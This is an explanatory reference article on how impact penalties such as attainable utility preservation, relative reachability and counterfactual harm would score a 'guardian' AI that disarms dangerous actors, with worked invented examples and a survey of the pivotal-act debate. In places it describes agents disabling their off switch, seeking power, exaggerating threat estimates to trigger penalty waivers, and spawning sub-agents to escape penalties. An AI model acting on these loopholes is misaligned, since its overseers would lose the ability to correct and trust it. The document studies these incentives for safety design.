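# How option-preserving penalties treat an AI that disarms dangerous actors

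## What option-preserving penalties measure and why disarmament counts against them

An impact penalty is a term in an AI's objective that lowers its score for making large changes to the world. Designers add one to limit damage that they did not think to forbid. Option-preserving penalties define change in terms of agents' options, meaning the goals that agents could reach if they tried. These penalties lower the AI's score when its actions remove options, and some formulas also lower it when its actions create or rescue them.

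That penalty is awkward for a guardian, an AI whose assigned job is to prevent catastrophes caused by others. If a militia is close to producing a nerve agent, or a company is about to finish a dangerous rival AI, the guardian's most direct remedy is disarmament, which means removing an actor's capacity to build or use a weapon or a dangerous AI, with or without consent. Disarmament deliberately takes options away from that actor, the target. It may also take some from bystanders, meaning anyone else whose options may change, and it may save bystanders from losing far more. Whether the penalty stops the guardian depends on whose options the formula covers, what state of the world it uses for comparison, whether it counts gains as well as losses, and how the AI uses the total.

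### Side effects and the penalties against them

Amodei, Olah and colleagues gave the classic statement of the problem behind these penalties in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water in its path, because its objective doesn't mention the vase. The designers can add a penalty for that vase, but a room holds many breakable things and nobody can list them all. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested a general penalty on changing the environment, called an impact regularizer, which could work as a preference for the least disruptive way to reach a goal or as a limited budget of impact. They treated this penalty as a stand-in for the real concern, harm to others, and wrote, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it."

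Language-model agents still cause unwanted side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The models made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Many of these cases involved ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked first. On unambiguous tasks, the rate among successful runs fell to 4.1%. The test did not measure how much harm the changes caused. Penalties do help. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), an explicit side-effect penalty cut the rate of harm to an absent team from 43.9% to 24.1%, but partly because the agents granted fewer favours overall (70.5%, down from 77.5%).

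Most proposals share a form that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out:

total reward = task reward − β · d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state of the world used for comparison, d measures how far the current state deviates from it, and β sets how heavily that deviation weighs against the task. Krakovna and colleagues explained the subtraction with two examples. An agent in a hurry can walk around a vase and lose only a little time, so even a modest penalty makes the detour worthwhile. An agent that has to make an omelette must break eggs, so the reward should be large enough to outweigh the penalty. A flat rule against irreversible change would forbid the omelette however large the reward.

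Disarming an actor is like making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. The target's loss of capacity is the task itself rather than a side effect, but a general measure of deviation counts it along with every other change.

### Attainable utility preservation

The best-known option-preserving penalty is attainable utility preservation, or AUP, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced. The designer gives the AI its main reward function R and also a set of auxiliary reward functions, R₁ to Rₙ, which stand for other goals that the AI might have had. For each auxiliary function the AI learns a value Qᵢ(s, a): how much reward it could still collect from Rᵢ, with later reward discounted, if it took action a in state s and from then on pursued Rᵢ as well as possible. This is its attainable utility for that goal. The penalty compares each value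 with the value of doing nothing, which the formula writes as ∅:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Dividing the penalty by Scale makes it a proportion of what the AI could achieve anyway, so the units of the auxiliary rewards cancel. The designer sets λ, which Turner and colleagues interpret loosely as the designer's belief about how badly R might be misspecified.

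Every Q in these formulas belongs to the AI that is acting. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call such measures indexical because they track the agent's own ability to bring things about. Relative reachability, the measure of Krakovna and colleagues, is also indexical. It averages, over all possible states of the world, how much harder each state has become for the agent to reach than in the baseline. The designers do not know the correct objective and hope to install it later, so they want the AI to stay able to pursue many objectives, expecting the correct one to be among them. Turner and colleagues found in small gridworlds (simulated worlds of a few squares) that five randomly generated auxiliary functions were enough to make an agent avoid side effects.

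AUP has no term for the target's options, but it can still penalize disarmament, because removing a rival may improve the guardian's own position. In an invented example, a guardian shares a pool of computers with a dangerous rival AI. The guardian could score 0.5 on each of four auxiliary goals while the rival runs, and 0.7 on each once the rival is gone. Penalty is then 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, Scale is 4 × 0.5 = 2, and the ratio is 0.4. If removing the rival earns a reward of 1, a guardian with λ = 0.67 (the default in *Conservative Agency*) gets a net reward of about 0.73 and goes ahead. With λ above 2.5, the net reward is negative and the guardian leaves the rival alone.

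This penalty has some justification, because an AI that removes its competitors does gain power, and AUP is meant to limit the power of an AI with a flawed objective. But the size of the penalty has no fixed relation to what anyone else loses. If the target is a distant chemical plant with no bearing on the guardian's auxiliary goals, AUP's penalty for destroying it is close to zero, even if the destruction also ruins a nearby town's water supply. Naiff and Goel also describe a loophole in which an agent penalized for gaining abilities creates a second agent, outside its control, whose gains the formula does not cover.

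The absolute-value bars make the penalty count gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included them to discourage the AI from avoiding shutdown. Suppose that doing nothing would lead to the AI's shutdown, after which it could achieve none of its auxiliary goals. By hiding or disabling the off switch, it would become more able to achieve them than if it had done nothing, and a penalty on losses alone would ignore that gain. In their off-switch test, the variant that counted only decreases disabled the switch, while the full version, which looked several steps ahead, left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference between the two kinds of penalty when they compared the agent with a world in which it had never acted. They also warned that penalizing every difference can get in the way of desirable change, which is what a guardian AI is assigned to bring about.

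### What the AI's action is compared with

The obvious baseline, the state of the world when the AI starts work, gives the AI a reason to resist any change, whoever causes it. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy simulation of a restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry human. Agents given a relative reachability or attainable-utility penalty with this starting-state baseline took the dish off the belt, because eating it would have been irreversible.

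Comparing the outcome with a world in which the AI never acted removes that incentive but creates another. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase breaks in the comparison world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Agents whose penalty counted every change rescued the vase, collected the reward and put it back on the belt. A guardian AI that behaved the same way would shut down a weapons plant, collect its reward and then return the plant to its operators.

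AUP therefore uses stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing in the AI's current situation. Each action is penalized only once, so the AI can't lower its penalty later by undoing the effects. The rescue can still be penalized if the measure counts gains as well as losses, while doing nothing has a penalty of zero by definition.

Measuring a penalty against what would happen if the AI did nothing is a serious problem when the AI is a guardian. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that doing nothing is a poor standard of safety for an AI driving a car on a highway. A guardian that sees an attack taking shape is in a similar position. The attack would happen if the guardian did nothing, so it incurs no penalty for letting it happen.

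The penalty also depends on how far ahead the AI projects both branches. If the attack is two years off and the projection is shorter than that, the AI's calculation includes the lost plant but omits the attack that the plant would have supplied. Turner and colleagues give a small example in which disabling an off switch one step early produces a penalty of 1 under the single-step comparison, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At their usual setting of γ = 0.996, the second figure is 250.

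### The goal side effect score

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) moved the measurement from the acting agent's abilities to those of other agents. Its example is a tall robot that puts a tool on a high shelf. The robot can still reach the tool, so a measure of its own abilities shows no loss, even though shorter agents can no longer use the tool.

Their setting is classical planning, in which an AI looks for a sequence of actions, a plan π, that leads from a known starting state to a goal. The designer supplies a list H of pairs (G, i), each standing for a goal G that some agent i could reach at the start, and gives each pair a weight w. The goal side effect score adds up the weights of the goals that the plan puts out of reach:

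Score(π) = Σ w(G, i), summed over the pairs in H where agent i can no longer reach G after π

In one example, a robot truck must drive to a factory, and it contaminates every cell it touches with oil that animals cannot cross. The direct route cuts a beaver off from a tree and a wood pile, and a raccoon off from a fountain. With all weights set to 1, the penalty for that route is 3. The truck can also clean up to three cells, and a route that makes good use of this cuts off only the wood pile, for a penalty of 1.

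The weights can represent how likely a given agent is to want a given goal next, or how important it is that the agent stays free to choose that goal, even if nobody expects it to. Either reading lets the designer treat a bakery and a bomb differently, but under the definition itself, a weapon use in H counts like any other use.

Two features of the score particularly disadvantage a guardian. First, it counts only goals that were reachable at the start and are unreachable after the plan, since Klassen and colleagues deliberately set positive effects aside. Second, it leaves out what agents might do to one another. For each agent-goal pair in H, the calculation checks whether the agent could reach the goal through its own actions right after the plan ends, and classical planning ordinarily assumes that no outside events occur while the plan runs. The model therefore omits any future attack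 by the target on its neighbours and counts disarmament only as the target's loss.

### An example with three ways of counting

The following example is this reference's own. It comes from no published source, and its numbers are there for easy arithmetic.

A target has 16 reachable goals. Eight of them need the same plant, five for weapons and three for civil uses such as making fertiliser. Ten neighbours, all bystanders, have 8 reachable goals each. The target will attack with probability p, and an attack would leave each neighbour with 2 goals. Closing the plant prevents the attack. Every goal has a weight of 1. An attack would not change the target's own options, and closing the plant would not remove any of the neighbours' goals. The guardian's own options are not counted, so this is a measure of other agents' abilities, as in Klassen and colleagues, with the risk of attack added.

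If the guardian does nothing, the target keeps its 16 goals and the ten neighbours can expect to keep 80 − 60p between them, because each stands to lose 6 with probability p. If the guardian closes the plant, the target keeps 8 goals and the neighbours keep all 80. The size of the impact of closing the plant, compared with inaction, depends on which of these differences count.

- **Every change.** The target's options differ by 8 and the neighbours' by 60p, and both differences count as impact. The charge is 8 + 60p.
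- **Losses caused by the guardian.** The target loses 8 and nobody else loses anything through the guardian's action. The charge is 8.
- **Net loss.** Options saved for the neighbours offset options taken from the target. The charge is 8 − 60p.

In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, these are three choices of a function f, which the measure applies to each difference d between baseline and outcome before summing them. Counting every change uses the absolute value |d|, as AUP does. Counting caused losses uses max(d, 0), which sets gains to zero. Counting net loss uses d itself. Krakovna and colleagues tested only |d| and max(d, 0), and noted that f can be chosen independently of the rest of the design.

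| Probability of attack | Every change | Losses caused by the guardian | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5% | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| 13.3% | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| 50% | 38 | 8 | −22 |
| 100% | 68 | 8 | −52 |

Counting every change gives the oddest result. At a 50% risk of attack, the guardian's penalty for closing the plant is 38 points, 30 of which are for options that the neighbours keep because of the closure. The penalty grows with the danger, so it is heaviest in the cases where people would want a guardian. This is the same problem as the vase on the conveyor belt, with ten neighbours in place of the vase. Lindner and colleagues make the general objection with the example of a factory AI that finds a costless way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. A penalty that ignores whether an impact is good or bad encourages the AI not to use it. AUP measures absolute change in the AI's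 own abilities, to keep it from resisting shutdown. That reason does not apply to neighbours' options, so a designer who extends the formula to other agents has no obvious need to keep the absolute value.

Counting the losses an action causes avoids that absurdity. The goal side effect score is 8 here, because eight of the target's goals become unreachable and all the neighbours' goals stay reachable. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes a recent penalty of the same type, which compares each action with stepwise inaction and averages only the negative changes. This way of counting does not account for the risk of attack. The penalty for closing the plant is 8 whether an attack is certain or impossible, and the penalty for inaction is 0 in both cases, so on this measure alone the guardian should never close the plant.

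Counting net loss does make the charge depend on p. The charge reaches zero at the break-even probability of 8/60, or about 13.3%. Above that, the measure favours disarmament over inaction. The break-even depends on the stakes, so it would be 6.7% with twenty neighbours, or 26.7% if the plant had supported all 16 of the target's goals. Plain addition weights every option equally, whoever holds it, whereas an inequality-averse power measure does not.

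The choice of baseline can change these results as much as the function f can. Suppose that the comparison is with the starting state, when the neighbours still had all 80 options, and that only losses count. The penalty for closing the plant is still 8, but inaction now has an expected penalty of 60p, because an attack would be a departure from the starting state. The break-even probability is again 13.3%, even though the formula includes no credit for rescues. The same incentive led the agent to take the sushi off the belt. Preventing irreversible changes is a defect in a restaurant but close to what a guardian is meant to do. However, a guardian with this baseline would also have reason to obstruct any other irreversible thing that people do, from demolishing a house to emigrating.

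### A veto or a choice among plans

A penalty of 8 has no practical meaning until the AI uses it, and the two main proposals use their totals differently.

AUP subtracts λ times the scaled penalty from the reward, and the AI acts only if the result is positive. A large enough penalty therefore stops it from acting. This happened in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, where reaching the goal ended the episode and left the agent unable to achieve any of its auxiliary goals. Penalty then equalled Scale, so the net reward for finishing was 1 − λ, and at any λ above 1 the agent never finished its task.

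In the example, suppose that preventing an attack is worth 100 to the guardian, or 100p in expectation, and that λ is 1 and the charge is used without AUP's scaling. The guardian then closes the plant when p exceeds 5% if the penalty charges for net loss, 8% if it charges for caused losses, and 20% if it charges for every change. If preventing an attack is worth only 68 and the penalty charges for every change, the guardian leaves the plant open even when the attack is certain.

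Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, goes further and builds the veto into the agent's structure. The agent has five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, keeping its impact low, and doing its task. The low-impact objective is a version of AUP that works from the agent's beliefs about a world it can only partly observe. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss on impact, and Nayebi proves that an optimal agent in the one-step version of the problem brings its impact penalty to zero. A guardian with this ordering would refuse to disarm anyone if disarmament changed its auxiliary measures at all. Whether it does depends on the auxiliary goals, which Nayebi leaves open. One suggested example is whether the off switch still works, which closing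 a chemical plant would not change.

The designer has to find a λ that makes the penalty strong enough to matter but not so strong that it blocks every action. The usual method is to start high and lower λ until the AI begins to act. Lindner and colleagues object that the useful range may be narrow, so a single reduction can take the AI from doing nothing to doing something unsafe. A few failed attempts are tolerable with a household robot, but probably not with a guardian that can shut down other people's weapons programmes.

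Klassen and colleagues use the score to choose among plans that complete the task, rather than subtracting it as a penalty. Their planner looks for a plan with the lowest score, and they call such a plan goal-preserving. Suppose the task is to end the plant's capacity to make weapons. Closing the whole plant scores 8, while removing the weapon equipment and leaving the fertiliser line running scores 5, so the planner picks the second plan. Leaving everything in place would score 0, but the planner doesn't consider it because it doesn't complete the task. Used this way, the score can favour the narrowest form of disarmament but cannot block it.

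The dispute over counting also matters much less when both plans prevent the attack and differ only in what they take from the target. The neighbours' 60p is then the same for each plan. The totals are 8 + 60p against 5 + 60p, 8 against 5, or 8 − 60p against 5 − 60p, depending on the counting rule, and the narrower plan's total is always 3 lower. What counts as a loss and whether rescues earn credit matter when inaction is one of the candidates.

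The obvious drawback is that somebody else has to get the goal right. If the intelligence about the target is wrong, a goal-preserving planner will disarm an actor who was no threat, and nothing in the score will prevent it. The impact budget that Amodei and colleagues mentioned would restrain the planner somewhat. Under a budget of 6 the guardian may remove the weapon equipment but may not close the plant, and under a budget of 4 it may do neither. All of this assumes that a narrow plan exists, but much of what a target owns may be dual-use capacity, meaning equipment or knowledge that serves both weapons and peaceful purposes. If the same reactor vessels make the fertiliser and the weapon, the only plan left is the one that scores 8.

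## The view that disarmament should be charged in full

On one view, the penalty of 8 should stand, whoever owns the plant and whatever they intend to do with it. The target's lost options count just as a bystander's would, and the options that the neighbours keep do not reduce the penalty. This looks perverse in the example, where the probability of attack is given. A real guardian would have to estimate that probability itself, and the case for the full penalty rests on what happens when the estimate is wrong or the guardian has something to gain from it.

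### Mistaken guardians and convenient exceptions

Suppose, in an invented extension of the example, that a guardian watches 1,010 such plants, each with its own ten neighbours. Ten of the owners will attack, and the other 1,000 are harmless. The guardian correctly flags 9 of the 10 attackers and wrongly flags 50 (5%) of the harmless owners, so each of its 59 suspects has a 15.3% chance of being an attacker. Under net counting, closing a plant is worthwhile when that chance is above 13.3%, so the guardian closes all 59. It takes 472 options from the owners and saves 540 for the neighbours.

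A small error in the guardian's false-alarm rate can make disarmament remove more options than it saves. If the guardian wrongly flags 10% of harmless owners while still believing the rate to be 5%, it has 109 suspects, and closing their plants removes 872 options to save the same 540. The guardian may not notice the error. If it estimates the number of attackers from the number of alarms, it will conclude that there are about 69 and put each suspect's chance of attacking at 57%, when the true figure is 8%. A full charge, set high enough, stops all of these closures, but it also lets the nine attacks that the guardian correctly foresaw go ahead.

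Waiving the penalty for disarming when the danger is great enough would make the penalty depend on the guardian's own estimate of the danger. If the guardian's objective is flawed, so that it earns credit for every threat it reports removing, real or not, then higher estimates bring it more credit and also trigger the waiver. The penalty is then switched off in the case the designer wanted it for. Alex Turner, lead author of *Conservative Agency*, argued in 2018 that an impact measure should not depend on the AI having learned human values correctly, since designers want the measure in case that learning fails. He later stopped endorsing the list of requirements that included this one, but the argument doesn't depend on the rest of the list.

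### Turner's argument about power

Turner also had a more general reason for restraining an AI whose goals might be wrong. Writing as TurnTrout on the forum LessWrong, he explained in 2018 that AUP tracks the AI's own abilities because people's abilities are complicated to measure. He later restated the idea in terms of power, meaning the ability to achieve a range of goals. He argued that an agent seems to have an incentive to hurt people only when doing so makes it more able to achieve its goal, unless hurting them is the goal. Penalizing the gain in ability removes that incentive, and the designer doesn't have to tell the AI who it might hurt or what those people want.

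Turner also uses power to explain why a slightly wrong objective could end in disaster. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, he said we should expect an AI that optimizes a stand-in for the real goal to do somewhat badly at the real one, but that this alone doesn't explain why everyone would die. He explains that outcome by the AI taking control away from people.

By 2020 he had proposed a formula to match. It drops the auxiliary goals, uses the AI's main reward function R and counts only increases:

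Penalty(s, a) = λ · max(E[V after a] − E[V after ∅], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

V is the most reward from R that the AI can expect to collect from a given state onwards. The top line is how much more future reward action a makes available than doing nothing would, and the bottom line is what the AI gives up by doing nothing for one step. Turner was 65% confident that, for superhuman AI, it is better to penalize increases in the agent's own attainable utility than increases in other attainable utilities.

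This only partially supports the full penalty, because the formula measures what the guardian gains, not what the target loses. The gain and the loss coincide when a guardian and a rival AI compete for the same computers. With a chemical plant, the penalty depends on when the guardian receives its reward. If it receives reward for every peaceful year, and closing the plant is its best move, then closing raises the reward it can expect later, so the penalty is roughly λ, the usual maximum. The penalty is zero if the guardian instead receives all its reward at the moment of closing, because the formula exempts immediate reward.

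Victoria Krakovna, the lead author of the relative reachability paper, doubted that catastrophes depend on power in this way. She imagined an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory and lets one escape. The resulting pandemic does not help the AI design viruses, so Turner's revised penalty would not apply to it, though it would apply to reading biology textbooks. In a comment on TurnTrout's original post, she also noted that a shutdown button might be a supervisor's signal or just an obstacle, and that a penalty on gains treats both alike. This ambiguity is serious for a guardian, which would be penalized for stopping the target's hackers from disabling it, just as it would for resisting its own operators.

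Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the same post that a measure can hardly be independent of human values, rule out every catastrophic plan and still let the AI do something useful.

Turner accepted that AUP would hinder good agents along with bad ones. Stopping a dangerous superintelligence early takes power, so he thought AUP would probably prevent an AI from securing the future on its own. By the time of the AXRP interview, he was inclined to think there was no clean way to stop an AI from seeking power while it still maximizes a utility function.

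### The dispute over pivotal acts

The most ambitious disarmament in this debate is a pivotal act, a single intervention drastic enough to move humanity off a dangerous path. In the usual example, the first developer to build a safe and very capable AI uses it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Andrew Critch, who worked with Turner on a paper about power-seeking, argued against planning for such an act in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He discussed how the plan would affect the organisation that adopts it and its rivals, and did not propose an impact penalty.

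Critch reconstructs the argument for the act as follows. Very capable AI could cause human extinction, and if the first group to build a safe one allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably cause it. The first group should therefore use its AI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepts both premises, except that he would say "the world allows" the other projects to continue, rather than the first group. He rejects the conclusion because the first group does not have to do everything itself. It can demonstrate its AI's capabilities to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation.

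The plan also does damage long before anyone carries it out. It requires staff who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and they may come to distrust one another. Once they have a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can shut them down. People who leave will tell other developers about the plan, and those developers will then race harder because they fear for their property and even their physical safety. The AI that carries out the attack could also be deceptive or misaligned.

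Critch still supports disarmament in emergencies. He thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware when, for instance, an AI has leaked onto the internet, but that AI developers should not be the ones planning them. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he imagined several states and companies each building part of a network of electromagnetic-pulse devices that could shut down rogue AI.

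Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, replied under that post that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence countries would face if they refused to take part. His example of a pivotal act had been to "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train AI, and he said he chose it to be frank about how frightening such acts are. He thinks no AI is both weak enough to be safe because of its weakness and powerful enough to prevent all other AIs.

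Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that a competent worldwide collaboration would be the better way to manage the arrival of such AI. Since there isn't one, he argued, preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever is in a position to do it, and some people will probably need to carry out a pivotal act. He also thought it morally imperative that this small group not directly decide how the future goes. They should end the immediate danger, then hand the larger decisions to a process that leaves room for moral progress. He thought that by far the most likely outcome was that people would fail to align the AI at all.

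Both sides see a hazard in one group holding that much power. They differ mostly about whether governments and other institutions would act on good evidence in time. Penalizing disarmament in full fits better with Critch's expectations, although he doesn't draw that inference. Rivals would have less to fear from a developer's AI if they could verify that it incurred a heavy penalty for disabling other people's computers. But if Soares is right about the institutions, the same penalty could block the only intervention left.

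### When the attack is certain

The main drawback of a full charge is that it still favours inaction when an attack is certain. Turner told AXRP that impact measures will have a lot of trouble where an AI has to make irreversible choices quickly and the right choice depends on what people really want. A guardian facing an attack has to make this kind of choice.

A guardian that may not disarm anyone can still warn others. Critch wants developers to take their evidence to outsiders, and in 2018 Turner considered a baseline in which the AI asks its engineers to inspect its plan and then does nothing for a month or two. Suppose the guardian gives its list of 59 suspects to independent inspectors who can tell the nine attackers from the harmless owners. Closing only the attackers' plants removes 72 options and saves 540, for a net gain of 468, compared with 68 if the guardian closes all 59 itself.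 Even if the inspectors reached only two of the nine in time, the net gain would be 104.

That comparison assumes that the inspectors make no mistakes and that the danger consists of many small threats. If a single attack could kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, arriving late once is enough for that to happen.

Another question is whether the penalty covers what the inspectors do next. TurnTrout described the general dilemma: an AI that is penalized for other agents' effects has an incentive to stop those agents, while an AI that is not has an incentive to get them to do what it would be penalized for doing itself. Penalizing the guardian for a closure that its warning led to gives it a reason to stay silent, but if such closures are exempt, a guardian that wants the plant closed can exaggerate.

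Competition makes it harder for developers to keep the full penalty for disarmament. Turner compared the amount of impact that developers allow an AI to the setting on a knob, and expected competitive pressure to lead some of them to turn it too far. A developer that keeps the setting low restrains only its own guardian AI, which then can't disarm a rival AI that has no penalty, even though that rival is the more likely target.

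### Charging more for harm than for failing to help

A less absolute version of the view would let the guardian disarm a target only when the expected benefit is well above the harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, worked out the mathematics of such a rule for medicine and other decisions. Their opening example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients survive, but half of those the second treatment kills, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it.

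Richens and colleagues compare what happened to a person with what would have happened under some default action, such as giving no treatment. If U is the person's utility, the harm h is

h = expected value of max(0, U under the default action − U under the chosen action)

The benefit is the same expression with the two utilities swapped, and benefit minus harm always equals the change in expected utility. An ordinary utility maximizer is therefore willing to do one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. To make it averse to harm, they subtract a further penalty:

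V = U − k · h

This report writes the weight as k instead of the original λ because AUP already uses λ. An agent that maximizes V requires 1 + k units of benefit for each unit of harm.

Richens and colleagues define harm for a single user of an AI. This reference extends their rule to the disarmament example, which has a target and ten neighbours with opposed interests. It takes inaction as the default, uses each party's number of options as its utility, and calculates harm and benefit separately for each party. Closing the plant harms the target by 8 and benefits the neighbours by 60p in expectation. Its value relative to inaction is 60p − 8(1 + k), so disarmament passes when p exceeds 8(1 + k)/60. Removing only the weapon equipment takes 5 options from the target, which lowers the threshold to 5(1 + k)/60.

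| Weight k | Closing the whole plant passes above | Removing only the weapon equipment passes above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 26.7% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| 6.5 | never | 62.5% |
| 11 | never | never |

With k at 0, an option taken weighs the same as an option saved, which is net counting. Raising k raises the threshold until it reaches 100%, after which the guardian leaves the plant alone even if the attack is certain. This is nearly a ban, but larger stakes can still outweigh the harm. Richens and colleagues used a weight as high as 100 when looking for the best dose of an antipsychotic drug. At that weight, even a certain attack would have to threaten at least 135 neighbours for the guardian to close the plant.

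The drug example also shows why a heavy weight may sacrifice less benefit in medicine than in disarmament. A doctor can lower a dose gradually, and Richens and colleagues found a dose that reduced expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the treatment's effect. A guardian can make a similar trade if it can remove the weapon equipment alone, but not if its only plan is to close the whole plant.

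The result also depends on keeping separate accounts for the target and the neighbours. If the guardian instead adds up everyone's options before measuring harm, the closure does no harm when an attack was coming, because the total is higher than it would have been without the closure. It does 8 points of harm only when no attack was coming. The break-even at k = 1 then falls to 23.5%, and disarmament is permitted against a certain attack however large k is. This method treats twelve or so people as if they were one person, whose gains can make up for their losses.

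Aversion to harm is different from aversion to risk. Richens and colleagues describe an AI assistant that manages an $80 investment and can make a trade that adds $10 to the return with certainty. A risk-averse assistant never makes that trade and prefers to reduce or cancel the investment, because its objective doesn't separate the losses it causes from ordinary market movements. A risk-averse guardian would also be too quick to close plants. Closing a plant replaces an uncertain future with a certain one, so a dislike of uncertainty lowers the threshold for closing it, whereas a dislike of doing harm raises that threshold.

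The harm-averse rule requires a causal model, since nobody can observe both what happened and what would have happened instead. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) found that, under certain assumptions, observational data are enough to estimate or bound the average harm from tools that help experts make predictions. A guardian would have far fewer cases to learn from, and after closing a plant it might never find out whether an attack would otherwise have happened.

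### Doing harm and allowing it

The usual moral reason for a positive k is that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Many people think it worse to kill someone than to let someone die, even when the deaths are otherwise alike. The medical principle "first, do no harm" puts a doctor's duty not to harm patients above the duty to benefit them. The guardian takes options away itself when it closes a plant, but if it does nothing and the target attacks, the target takes them away.

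This reasoning is most convincing for bystanders. Suppose that closing the plant also cuts off a nearby farm's fertiliser, so the farmers lose two options. The harm rises from 8 to 10, and the threshold at k = 1 rises from 26.7% to 33.3%. The farmers have threatened nobody, so they can fairly object to losing options for other people's safety. The target has a weaker complaint about losing the means to attack its neighbours, but the formula multiplies both losses by the same k.

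The distinction is also weaker for someone whose job is to protect people. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown has only allowed the death, but few would accept that as an excuse. Richens and colleagues can account for this because their default action need not be inaction. For a negligent medical decision, they suggest measuring harm against standard clinical policy. If the standard policy for a guardian were to close plants like this one, leaving the plant open would be the harmful choice, since the neighbours would lose 60p relative to the default and the target would gain 8. At k = 1, the guardian should then leave the plant open only if the risk is below 6.7%. This is half the threshold without the harm penalty, whereas the same penalty doubled the threshold when the default was inaction.

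The distinction between doing and allowing harm can justify a positive k only after somebody has decided what the guardian should do by default. If nobody has authorised it to disarm anyone, inaction is the sensible default, and it is easy to justify giving extra weight to the harm the guardian does. If it has a clear mandate to disarm a particular target, the better reason for extra weight is that the guardian may be wrong, but that reason has limits. A k of 1 stops the guardian from closing the 59 suspects' plants, because each suspect's 15.3% chance of attacking is below the 26.7% threshold. It does not stop a guardian that misjudged its error rate and put each chance at 57%. That would take a k of about 3.3, which would also prevent a guardian with accurate estimates from closing a plant when the chance of attack was actually 50%.

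## The view that everyone's options should be added together

A guardian does not need a default action if it measures what everyone is able to achieve and compares the futures its available actions would lead to. Waiting is then one action among others. On this view, disarming someone is acceptable when it protects more options than it removes, with the target's options counted in the same way as anyone else's.

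Net counting is the simplest version, but it doesn't account for how few options a person may have left. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, developed a measure that gives more weight to people with few options. They proposed it as an objective for general-purpose AI in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and rebuilt it from axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026).

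The AI tries to increase this measure, whereas it would try to keep a penalty low. In the basic version, the AI's only objective is to raise human power over the long run. A guardian with this objective would have a reason to prevent an attack even if nobody had assigned it that job.

### From goals to bits of power

In this model, a goal is any condition that a person might want the world to meet. For each person and each goal, the AI estimates how likely the person would be to reach the goal if they pursued it. Delay lowers the estimate, because a discount factor γₕ, which is below 1, applies to every step the person has to wait. The result is the person's capability C for that goal. It is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the goal is out of reach. In between,

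C(now) = γₕ · expected value of C(next step)

A person's individual power I combines these capabilities across all the goals they might have:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over the person's possible goals

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options over uncertain ones. With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham prefer, and delay ignored, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a sum of 2, or 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes, has four goals, each with a capability of one half. Their sum is 4 × (½)² = 1, or 0 bits. A person who can reach N goals with certainty has log₂ N bits, so the target's 16 goals amount to 4 bits and each neighbour's 8 goals to 3.

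The logarithm comes from an axiom that the power from independent choices should add up. For example, four possible dinners (2 bits) and eight possible films (3 bits) make 32 possible evenings (5 bits). Another axiom, neutrality, makes power depend on how attainable goals are, not what they are, so a goal that needs a weapon counts the same as an equally attainable goal that needs fertiliser.

More options don't always mean more power, because the AI's estimates allow for human error. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person picks from a menu and makes more mistakes as the menu grows. The person has the most power when the menu has about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) items, where β measures how reliably the person picks the right one. If β and ζ are both 2, that is about six items.

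Basing the measure on goals also avoids a weakness of empowerment, an older information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions influence its future states. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that an assistant maximizing empowerment can choose an interface that gives its user broad influence over things irrelevant to any goal, instead of one that lets the user attain every goal they might have.

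### Combining different people's power

An AI that looks after one person's power can reduce someone else's, as Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, found in simulations. Heitzig and Potham therefore combine everyone's individual power into an aggregate P:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I), summed over people

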